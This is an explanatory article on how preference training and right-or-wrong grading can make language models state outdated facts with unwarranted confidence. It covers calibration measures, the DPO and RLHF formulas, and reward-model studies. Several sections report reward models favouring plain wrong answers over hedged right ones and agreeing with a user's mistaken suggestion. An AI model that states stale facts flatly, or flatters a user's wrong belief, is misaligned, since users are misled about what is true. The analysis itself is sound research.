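# How training on human feedback affects the confidence with which language models state outdated facts

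## Feedback training, outdated facts and measures of confidence

Large language models learn facts from text, and the latest date that text represents is the model's training cutoff, which can differ from the date the developer states. For example, a football club dismisses its head coach, Varga, in June and hires Lindqvist. In September, a fan asks a model with a March training cutoff who coaches the club. If the model cannot look anything up, its most likely answer is "Varga", because its training data contains many reports that name Varga as head coach and none that name Lindqvist. That answer was true in March, but if the model words it as "The head coach is Varga", the fan gets no warning that it may no longer be true.

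Developers usually tune a language model into an assistant before releasing it to the public, partly by training it towards answers that people prefer. The finished assistant usually answers in a fluent, assured tone. This tuning may make outdated facts sound as certain as current ones, because people may prefer direct answers to hedged ones, and a person rating an answer may not know that the coach it names has left. But the tuning could also teach caution, and the untuned model may already have been just as certain about Varga.

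### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given a question, it continues the text in a likely way, which may not be an answer. When asked what a list in a short program was for, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant-like model whose training method many later developers followed.

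The work began with instruction tuning, which is further training on example instructions and good answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and trained GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next came human comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs OpenAI fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The usual assumption behind the fit, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers to the chance that a person prefers A:

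$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Truth affects this formula only through the contractors' choices. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were each judged by only one of them to save money.

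In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that it would score higher. A reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was fitted to, so the developer also charges a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

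$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the instruction-tuned model it started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the two models have drifted apart, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty has another use that matters for confidence. It helps to keep the model's answers varied, where a model that chased the score alone could collapse onto single high-scoring answers. The trade-off even has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability grows or shrinks with its reward.

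Rafailov and colleagues used that solution to remove the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares an answer's present probability with its probability at the start. Training widens the gap in favour of the preferred answer, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Suppose the two answers are "The head coach is Varga" and "Varga, as of this spring, but do check". Both name the same man, so the pair carries no information about who coaches the club, and the whole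 push goes into the manner of answering. A rater who likes the flat answer pushes the model towards flat answers. A rater with the opposite taste pushes it towards dated ones.

InstructGPT shows that raters can push a model toward too much hedging or too little. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit at high speed by a cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that this came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. The same model accepted a false premise and offered theories about why people should eat socks after meditating. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate faults and did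 not count how often the faults occur, so the examples do not establish a general tendency. They do show that preference training (RLHF, DPO and related methods) does not always remove hedges. Open questions made up only 12.4% of the prompts used for the reward model, so most of the feedback did not concern facts.

Recent models go through a further stage of training, in which a program checks their answers. The program usually compares the final answer with a key in mathematics and runs the code in programming, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this kind of training has become the dominant way to tune reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied instruction tuning, then DPO, then training on checked answers to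 mathematics problems and to instructions with precise constraints. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 Instruct, a more recent open model, went through the same three stages in the same order. None of the checks in Tülu 3 would catch an answer that names a coach who has since left, and a key to questions about coaches would itself go out of date.

A difference between a base model and a finished assistant can therefore come from any of several training stages, not only preference training. Lambert and colleagues released a copy of their models after each stage, which lets other researchers separate the effects. Their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 55.7% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, after instruction tuning and 55.4% after DPO. Over the same stage, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares answers with those of a reference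 model, rose from 30.4% to 49.8%. These scores suggest that DPO made the judging model much more likely to prefer the answers but barely changed factual recall. Neither test measures confidence, so the higher win rate may have come from layout, completeness or tone.

### Four cases to keep apart

A changeable fact is one of a kind that changes over time, such as who coaches a club, whether or not it has changed yet. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) built a test of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about such facts, 4,886 of them about head coaches. They also pointed out that Juneau will very probably still be the capital of Alaska in twenty years, while almost nobody can predict who will be governor then. Ideally, a model would be less confident about the governor than about the capital, even while both answers are still right.

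"Varga" is an outdated fact because it was true when the training data was written but is false when the fan asks. If a neighbouring club has kept its coach since March, the model's answer about that club is a changeable fact that is still true. Doubt would have been reasonable there too, since the model cannot tell which of the two clubs has changed its coach.

When a question concerns an event after the cutoff, such as who won a cup final in July, the model has no old answer to repeat. It can guess, or it can abstain by declining to give a definite answer or by giving one only with a clear statement of uncertainty. If it invents a score and a goalscorer, that is a confabulation, an answer that was never true. Confabulations can also concern old and settled matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite evaluations in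 which leading models made up court decisions and presented them with complete confidence.

Researchers often call all wrong answers "hallucinations", which obscures an important difference here between invented and outdated answers. An invented court decision has no support in the training data, whereas "Varga" has a great deal, perhaps hundreds of match reports, so a method that detects invention by looking for weak support could easily fail to flag it. However, training text from many years names many different coaches, usually without a date, and Dhingra and colleagues warn that a model may average over the conflict and end up with low confidence in any of the correct names. When asked to fill in Real Madrid's head coach in 2015, one of their models, trained without dates on news from 2010 to 2018, answered Zinedine Zidane instead of Carlo Ancelotti. The model mixed up years within its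 training period, so its error belongs to none of the four cases, although a careless test might count it as an outdated fact.

None of the models that Dhingra and colleagues tested could predict the facts that changed after the training period. When a model answers from memory, tuning it on old text cannot supply the name Lindqvist and can, at most, make the model suitably doubtful about Varga.

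### Three forms of confidence

Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. The model produces the answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Varga" takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95, the product is 0.57. Long answers get small products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often correct for length by taking a root, in this case the square root, which is about 0.75. The confidence value therefore depends on whether researchers make this correction and, in a longer sentence, on which tokens they count as the answer.

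Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model uses to indicate how sure it is, such as "90% sure" or "I am fairly certain". It usually appears only when the user asks for it. Assured wording is a flat statement with no hedge, no date and no advice to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class hedges and refusals as behavioural signals, and ordinary readers notice these without asking.

The fan's answer shows how far the three measures can diverge. The model writes "The head coach is Varga", which sounds certain. Its token confidence is 0.57, with most of the remaining probability on the names of earlier coaches, so by that measure the model is close to undecided. When asked how sure it is, it replies "95%". A developer with access to the probabilities could have attached a warning, but the fan sees only text. Another assistant might give "Varga" a probability of 0.97 and still add "please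 check the club's website", because its tuning taught it to add that to every answer about sport. This hedge does little for the fan, since the assistant would also add it to an answer about a coach who retired in 1990 and whose dates nobody disputes.

Evidence about one form of confidence does not carry over to the others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work in which a model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well but its stated confidence did not, and other work that found the reverse. Preference training acts on the probabilities of whole answers, including their wording, so it could change an answer's tone while hardly changing the probability of the name, given that tone.

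### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

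$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers and $N$ is the total number of answers. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the answers. Zhu and colleagues used ten groups of equal width.

Suppose a model names the coaches of ten clubs. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.8, and four of these are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.4, and two of these are right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If later training adds 0.2 to every confidence without changing any answers, the confidences become 1.0 and 0.6 while the accuracies stay at 0.8 and 0.4, so the ECE rises to 0.20.

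That change did not alter how the answers rank by confidence. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in ten, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in two, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Adding 0.2 to every confidence leaves it at 0.71. The inflated model is no longer calibrated, but a developer who knew about the inflation could subtract it and recover the original confidences.

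A model can also stay calibrated while its confidence stops ranking right answers above wrong ones. If it gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, since six of the ten are right. Its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which club to look up.

Now leave the original model alone and let time pass. Two of the clubs for which it gave a right answer at 0.8 dismiss their coaches. The high-confidence group now has two right answers out of five, the ECE rises from zero to 0.20, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. All four combinations, with these invented numbers, look like this:

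| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence, no coach replaced | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Confidence raised by 0.2, no coach replaced | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Original confidence, two coaches replaced | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Confidence raised by 0.2, two coaches replaced | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An ECE of 0.20 can thus come from inflated confidence or from ageing facts, and the ECE alone is not enough to identify the cause. Testing a model only on outdated facts does not help either. If the model repeats the old answer every time, its accuracy is zero, its ECE equals its average confidence, and its AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to rank.

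### The two comparisons

Measuring the effect of feedback training requires comparing a tuned model with the untuned model it came from, using the same questions and the same measure of confidence. Copies saved after each training stage are best because they let researchers separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning and training on checked answers. Developers seldom publish such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although they describe their review as an illustration and may have missed cases.

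The researcher also needs to compare outdated facts with current facts of the same kind, such as coaches with coaches, that are about equally prominent in the training data. Otherwise the model's confidence about a famous coach who has left and an obscure one who has stayed would differ because one is more famous.

To tell whether tuning removed a useful warning, we have to compare confidence in outdated and current answers in both the base model and the tuned model. Suppose a base model gives outdated answers an average confidence of 0.5 and current ones 0.8, and the tuned model gives 0.95 to both. Then tuning has erased a difference that could have warned the user. If the base model already gave 0.8 to both, tuning would have raised its confidence without erasing any difference, and the warning would be missing because of the original training on text.

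## Why rewarding preferred answers could raise confidence in old facts

### Calibration to the training text

Initial training penalizes a language model according to the probability $q$ it gave the actual next token. The penalty is $-\log q$, which is zero when $q$ is 1 and grows very large as $q$ approaches 0. This penalty, called log loss or cross-entropy, discourages overconfidence. Suppose the model meets 100 passages that it cannot tell apart, of which 80 continue with "Varga" and 20 with his predecessor. Giving "Varga" a probability of 0.8 produces an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. A probability of 0.95 produces 0.64, because the 20 misses are penalized so heavily, and a probability of 0.6 produces 0.59.

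Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Another such rule is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that only the true frequencies minimise it. The ECE lacks this property, since giving every answer the same confidence can also bring it to zero.

The reasoning may extend from single tokens to whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose that on questions where this share is 70%, the model is right only 60% of the time. It could then lower its loss by moving some probability away from the favoured answer whenever the share is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model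 is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial proof, that training a base model makes every improvement that is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers would divide among the different meanings. That is plausible for a short factual answer and less so for one that follows a long chain of reasoning. Preference training minimises a different quantity, so the theory does not guarantee that a tuned model is calibrated.

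Even an ideal base model would have no guarantee of being well calibrated on outdated facts. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration is always relative to a particular set of questions and answers, and they assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. If that text stops in March, a quiz about who coaches which club could meet the assumption in March but not in September. A well-calibrated 0.8 for "Varga" in March is no guide to the chance that he still has the job in September. The model may still have learned to assign lower confidence to answers about coaches, from years of text in which clubs replace them, and preference training could preserve or remove that doubt.

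### The formula for the tuned model

The exact optimum of the trade-off between reward and drift, as Rafailov and colleagues give it, is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. In a comparison of two answers, A and B, it cancels:

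$$\log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi(B|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

The logarithm of such a ratio is called the log-odds. A given reward advantage adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever their starting value. With $\beta$ at 0.5, an advantage of 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same advantage means raters prefer answer A about 73% of the time, or at odds of about 2.7 to one. A moderate preference among raters can therefore produce a much larger shift in the model's odds when $\beta$ is small.

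However, the base model's calibration matters only to the extent that the earlier instruction tuning has left it intact. The usual training algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, also only approximate this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

### A uniform taste for plain answers

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a common explanation for overconfidence: annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model then learns to sound sure. The paper cites earlier work for the annotators' preference rather than measuring it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found reward models that favoured high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality.

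In an invented example, a starting model gives a plain answer, one without a caveat like "as of March", 80% of the time when the fact is stable, such as a capital city, and 40% of the time when it is changeable, such as a team's coach. The reward model scores plain answers 1 point higher on every topic, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After training, the odds of a plain answer rise from 4 to about 29.6 on stable facts (about 97% of answers) and from 0.67 to about 4.9 on changeable ones (about 83%).

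The gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about 14, but in log-odds it is still 1.79, because training added 2 to both sides. The 83% applies to coaches who have left as well as those who have stayed, because a model answering from memory cannot tell them apart.

After tuning, the fan can infer much less from a plain answer about whether a fact may have changed. Suppose he asks about stable and changeable facts equally often. Before tuning, one in three plain answers concerned a changeable fact. After tuning, 46% do, close to the half he would expect if the wording carried no information. A caveat is now a stronger sign that a fact is changeable, since caveats are five times as common on changeable facts as on stable ones, up from three times. But they appear on only 17% of changeable questions, down from 60%.

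A developer, however, could recover the original 80% and 40% by asking the same questions many times, counting the caveats and subtracting 2 from the log-odds. Training also leaves the names in the answers unchanged, because the reward in this example depends only on how the answer is phrased.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports an early experiment in which a model tuned with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. Raising the temperature divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can correct log-odds that training has multiplied. A uniform bonus for plain answers instead adds a constant to the log-odds, which a temperature change cannot fully undo. In the example above, dividing by 2.5 would return plain answers on stable facts to about 79%, almost their original share, but would leave changeable facts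 at 65% instead of 40%. A correction fitted to stable facts could therefore look successful and still leave answers about coaches too confident. The 2022 paper also warns that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that this kind of adjustment cannot repair.

Developers can also repeat the process, starting each round from the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, $k$ such rounds are equivalent to one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Two rounds would raise the shares of plain answers in the example to 99.5% and 97.3%, and three rounds to 99.9% and 99.6%. The gap in log-odds is still 1.79, but after three rounds only about one changeable question in 270 gets a caveat. An ordinary user would not notice a pattern, and a developer would need thousands of samples to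 measure it. The equivalence is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because in the paper's experiments it held for the reward model's score but not for the true reward, which was higher with repeated rounds than with a lower $\beta$.

### Right-or-wrong grading

The reward can also come from a program that checks answers against a key, and the formula for the optimum stays the same. This grading gives a model an incentive to sound sure, whether or not people prefer confident answers.

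In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a grader that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts, even when $p$ is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores answers against a rubric. Even there, they suspected that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that includes something made up.

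A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$. To place the threshold at a chosen confidence $t$, the grader charges

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question, so that a grader can check whether the model abstains when it should. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, but their paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

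Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns benchmarks, not human raters. The published summary of a talk by co-author Vempala, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extends the argument to the tuning stage, which the summary describes as penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. However, Kalai and colleagues also credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

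Outdated facts also fit the theory only in part. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors in base models to facts that occur just once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. "Varga" occurs hundreds of times, and their formal model of such facts assumes that each question has a single correct answer that never changes. The incentive to guess still applies, because a model with well-founded doubts about Varga gains nothing by declining to name him. But a grader that checks only for the name would give full marks to "Varga, as of March" for as long as its answer key lists Varga, so such grading discourages abstention more than it discourages answers that include a date.

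Grading against an answer key also differs from a uniform preference for confidence because its effect depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the model's answers are right 95% of the time on stable facts and 60% on changeable ones, and the key is up to date. Answering then earns an average of 0.95 points more than abstaining on stable facts and 0.60 more on changeable ones. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training adds 1.9 to the log-odds of answering on stable facts and 1.2 on changeable ones, so the model answers both more often, but the gap between their log-odds grows. If the key is as old as the training text, the difference in reward largely disappears.

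### The date of the judgement

Even raters who check every answer and don't prefer confident ones could teach a model to state old facts without hedging. They judge an answer on the day they see it, but the public reads similar answers from the model for months or years afterwards. This is an inference from how the training works and does not appear in any of the papers discussed so far.

Suppose 20% of clubs change their coach each year. Varga had the job in March, so in June, when a rater looks him up, there is about a 95% chance that he still has it. The rater will nearly always find the name correct and the caveat superfluous. Two years after that, the chance is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 61%, but the model still words its answer in the way that suited 95%. The decline depends on how fast facts of each kind change, if wrong answers never become right again:

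| Share of such facts that change each year | Right on the day of rating | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 20% | 95% | 76% | 61% |
| 50% | 95% | 48% | 24% |

All four kinds of fact have the same accuracy on the day of rating, so a record of which answers were right shows no difference between them. A model that followed a threshold of 0.75 should stop giving a definite answer about the coach after roughly 13 months, but it couldn't learn to do this from the June ratings.

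Base models have a similar problem because their training text also ends on some date, but that text covers many years, so a model can learn from it that clubs replace their coaches. Ratings collected over a few weeks in June contain much less evidence of change, because only about one coach in 18 will have left since March. Those ratings can reward plain answers about coaches as strongly as plain answers about capitals, which is reasonable at the time.

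### Raters who reward caveats

The same training can also lower confidence in old facts. Developers can tell raters to reward a caveat about the training cutoff, and OpenAI's instructions to reward epistemic humility may have contributed to InstructGPT's excessive hedging. If raters preferred such caveats on questions about coaches and plain answers on questions about capitals, tuning would strengthen the model's distinction between facts that change often and facts that rarely do. Developers can also retrain the reward model, as Leng and colleagues did to make one prefer low stated confidence on worse answers. A rater who asks only whether the answer is right today has little reason to prefer a caveat, so that preference would have to come from instructions or from raters who think about later readers.

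The starting model from the plain-answer example, with $\beta$ still at 0.5, ends up in very different places depending on what raters reward:

| Reward advantage | Plain answers, stable facts | Plain answers, changeable facts | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 80% | 40% | 40 | 1.79 |
| 1 for plain answers on both | 97% | 83% | 14 | 1.79 |
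| 1 for caveats on both | 35% | 8% | 27 | 1.79 |
| 1 for plain answers on stable facts, 1 for caveats on changeable ones | 97% | 8% | 88 | 5.79 |
| 1 for plain answers on stable facts, 1.9 on changeable ones | 97% | 97% | 0 | about 0 |

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need to measure the log-odds of a plain answer for stable and changeable facts, in the same model, just before and after preference training. If plain answers become more common for both kinds of fact and the gap in log-odds stays the same, a uniform preference for plain answers is the likely cause. A wider gap, with fewer plain answers on changeable facts, would mean that the feedback rewarded caveats where they are useful. If the gap closes, training has removed the distinction between the two kinds of fact, which a uniform preference cannot do at the optimum. Comparing only percentage points would be misleading,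 because a uniform preference for either plain answers or caveats makes the gap look smaller.

Rating answers too early could produce the same pattern as a preference for plain answers, so the timing argument needs a separate experiment. Researchers could collect plain and caveated answers from a model with a March cutoff, then have one group of raters judge them by the facts of that June and another by the facts two years later. They could then train a copy of the model on each set of ratings. The two copies should behave alike if raters only prefer assurance. If the date matters, the copy trained on the later ratings should add more caveats to its answers about coaches than the other copy does, with little difference in their answers about capitals.

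## What human raters and reward models prefer

Two preferences among raters could produce the bonus for plain answers. Raters might reward added assurance, as in "I'm certain it's Varga", or they might only mark down doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Varga". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both preferences in human comparisons, in a reward model and in language models before and after RLHF. They also tested how readers respond to the wording. They call phrases of certainty strengtheners and phrases of uncertainty weakeners. An answer with neither is a plain statement.

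### Human comparisons

The comparisons came from four data sets used to train a reward model released by the open-source project OpenAssistant. They include OpenAI's comparisons of answers and of summaries, and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. Zhou and colleagues found weakeners in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and in 4.47% of those that won. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in losing texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than strengthened ones. Weakened texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. So the raters preferred plain statements to those with either kind of phrase, and preferred strengtheners to weakeners.

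These effects are small. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the figures imply that about 47% of texts with a weakener won, compared with 48% of those with a strengthener.

Part of the effect may come from differences in content rather than a taste for confident wording, because hedged answers tend to be worse. Zhou and colleagues also gave nine assistants from 2023 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Most of the prompts told the assistants to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. If the texts in the preference data follow the same pattern, a rater who cares only about accuracy would reject more of the weakened ones. The title of one of the four data sets also describes it as synthetic, so some comparisons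 may not reflect a person's taste.

### Scores from reward models

A reward model can turn a slight tendency in its training data into a large difference in score. Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model on 183 question-response pairs, using 30 common phrases. The questions took the form "What is the capital of X?", and the responses were phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, responses expressing certainty 0.82, and responses expressing uncertainty −1.86.

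The gap between plain and weakened responses is about 5.9 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means people would prefer the plain response about 99.7% of the time. In the human comparisons, if "9% less often" means nine percentage points, plain texts were preferred to weakened ones about 54.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.18 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because real texts differ in many other ways that dilute the effect of one phrase. The test responses were also fragments, which a reward model may score erratically.

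Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested newer reward models on complete answers in *One Bias After Another*. They wrote each answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Five reward models scored right and wrong answers in both forms, on four sets of questions about general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. One was the OpenAssistant reward model, which is built on DeBERTa, an older language model. The other four, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI, were close to the best available. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model with some competence in the subject should score the plain right answer highest, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

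In the table, the accuracy loss is an average over all four sets of questions, and the other columns are for MMLU. The last two columns split the questions by whether the reward model picks the right answer when neither answer has a hedge.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge | Hedged form preferred, wrong answers | Plain form preferred, right answers, model ranks correctly | Plain form preferred, right answers, model ranks wrongly |
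|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 points | 37.6% | 64.1% | 48.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 2.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 6.1% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 28.3% | 95.8% | 82.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 2.4% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Fein and colleagues report that reward models' accuracy, the share of cases in which they score a right answer above a wrong one, drops by an average of 22.6% when only the right answer is hedged. The figure is in percentage points, since the five losses in the table average 22.6. Their results for the separate test sets put average accuracy with the hedge at about 44%, which implies about 66% without it and a relative fall of about a third. At 44%, the reward models score a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy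 fell least, but it had less room to fall because it was already about 50% without any hedge.

The paper reports that all five reward models significantly prefer direct wrong answers to hedged ones, but its detailed results show that the AllenAI model preferred the hedged form of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, where the wrong options are chosen for their plausibility. A reward model can therefore learn to favour hedging in some cases where it is useful.

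On MMLU, the Skywork models scored the plain form above the hedged one at least 95% of the time, both on questions they ranked correctly and on questions they ranked wrongly. There is therefore little sign that they penalized hedges only where they could identify the right answer, since the plain form should then lose its advantage on the questions they ranked wrongly. The result resembles the uniform preference in the theoretical argument, although win rates don't measure the size of the score gap, which could still differ between the two groups of questions.

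A reward model can also be out of date. Developers typically build it from the instruction-tuned model, as Leng and colleagues note, so its knowledge also ends at a cutoff. In September it would probably still score "Varga" above "Lindqvist", and it would treat a hedged "Varga" like any other hedged answer that it scores as correct. On MMLU, the Skywork models prefer the plain form of such answers more than 99% of the time. The predictions about "Varga" are inferences from how developers build reward models, since Fein and colleagues did not test outdated facts separately.

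Fein and colleagues added a suggestion, "I think the answer is …", to questions for which each reward model otherwise ranked the answers correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. If the fan misremembers and asks "It's still Varga, isn't it?", a reward model could therefore score a flat yes higher both because it agrees with him and because it matches what the model learned before the cutoff.

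### High and low confidence scores

Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They took pairs of a better and a worse answer from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They attached a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), then compared versions of the same answer that differed only in this score.

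Leng and colleagues mainly tested ArmoRM, a reward model for RLHF, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model whose probabilities can serve as reward scores. Both consistently favoured the high number, on worse answers as well as better ones. When the better answer had a low number and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without numbers. Other reward models showed the same bias to varying degrees. The bias weakened but persisted when the researchers removed the instruction and left only the number.

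Leng and colleagues compared high confidence scores with low ones, but never with no score, so their result could reflect a penalty on doubt rather than a preference for certainty. Zhou and colleagues found no such preference in the human data. Human raters are unlikely to have taught the models this bias directly, because preference data seldom contain confidence scores. The models may have generalized it from phrases of doubt, or from a link between doubt and error in ordinary text.

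Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They attached each label to right answers and checked whether a reward model preferred higher labels on the questions where it could pick out the right answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.35 for the best model, Skywork-Llama-8B, and almost exactly zero for the OpenAssistant model. The preferred label thus depends only weakly, if at all, on whether the reward model can pick out the right answer.

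### Language models before and after RLHF

If reward models penalize doubt, language models trained on their scores should express less of it. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which they classify as a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an RLHF model. The first two used more phrases expressing doubt than certainty, while the RLHF model did the opposite. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed a similar reversal between the base versions and the finished assistants, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning. The GPT-3 comparison can do so only if the three models do not differ in other ways that matter.

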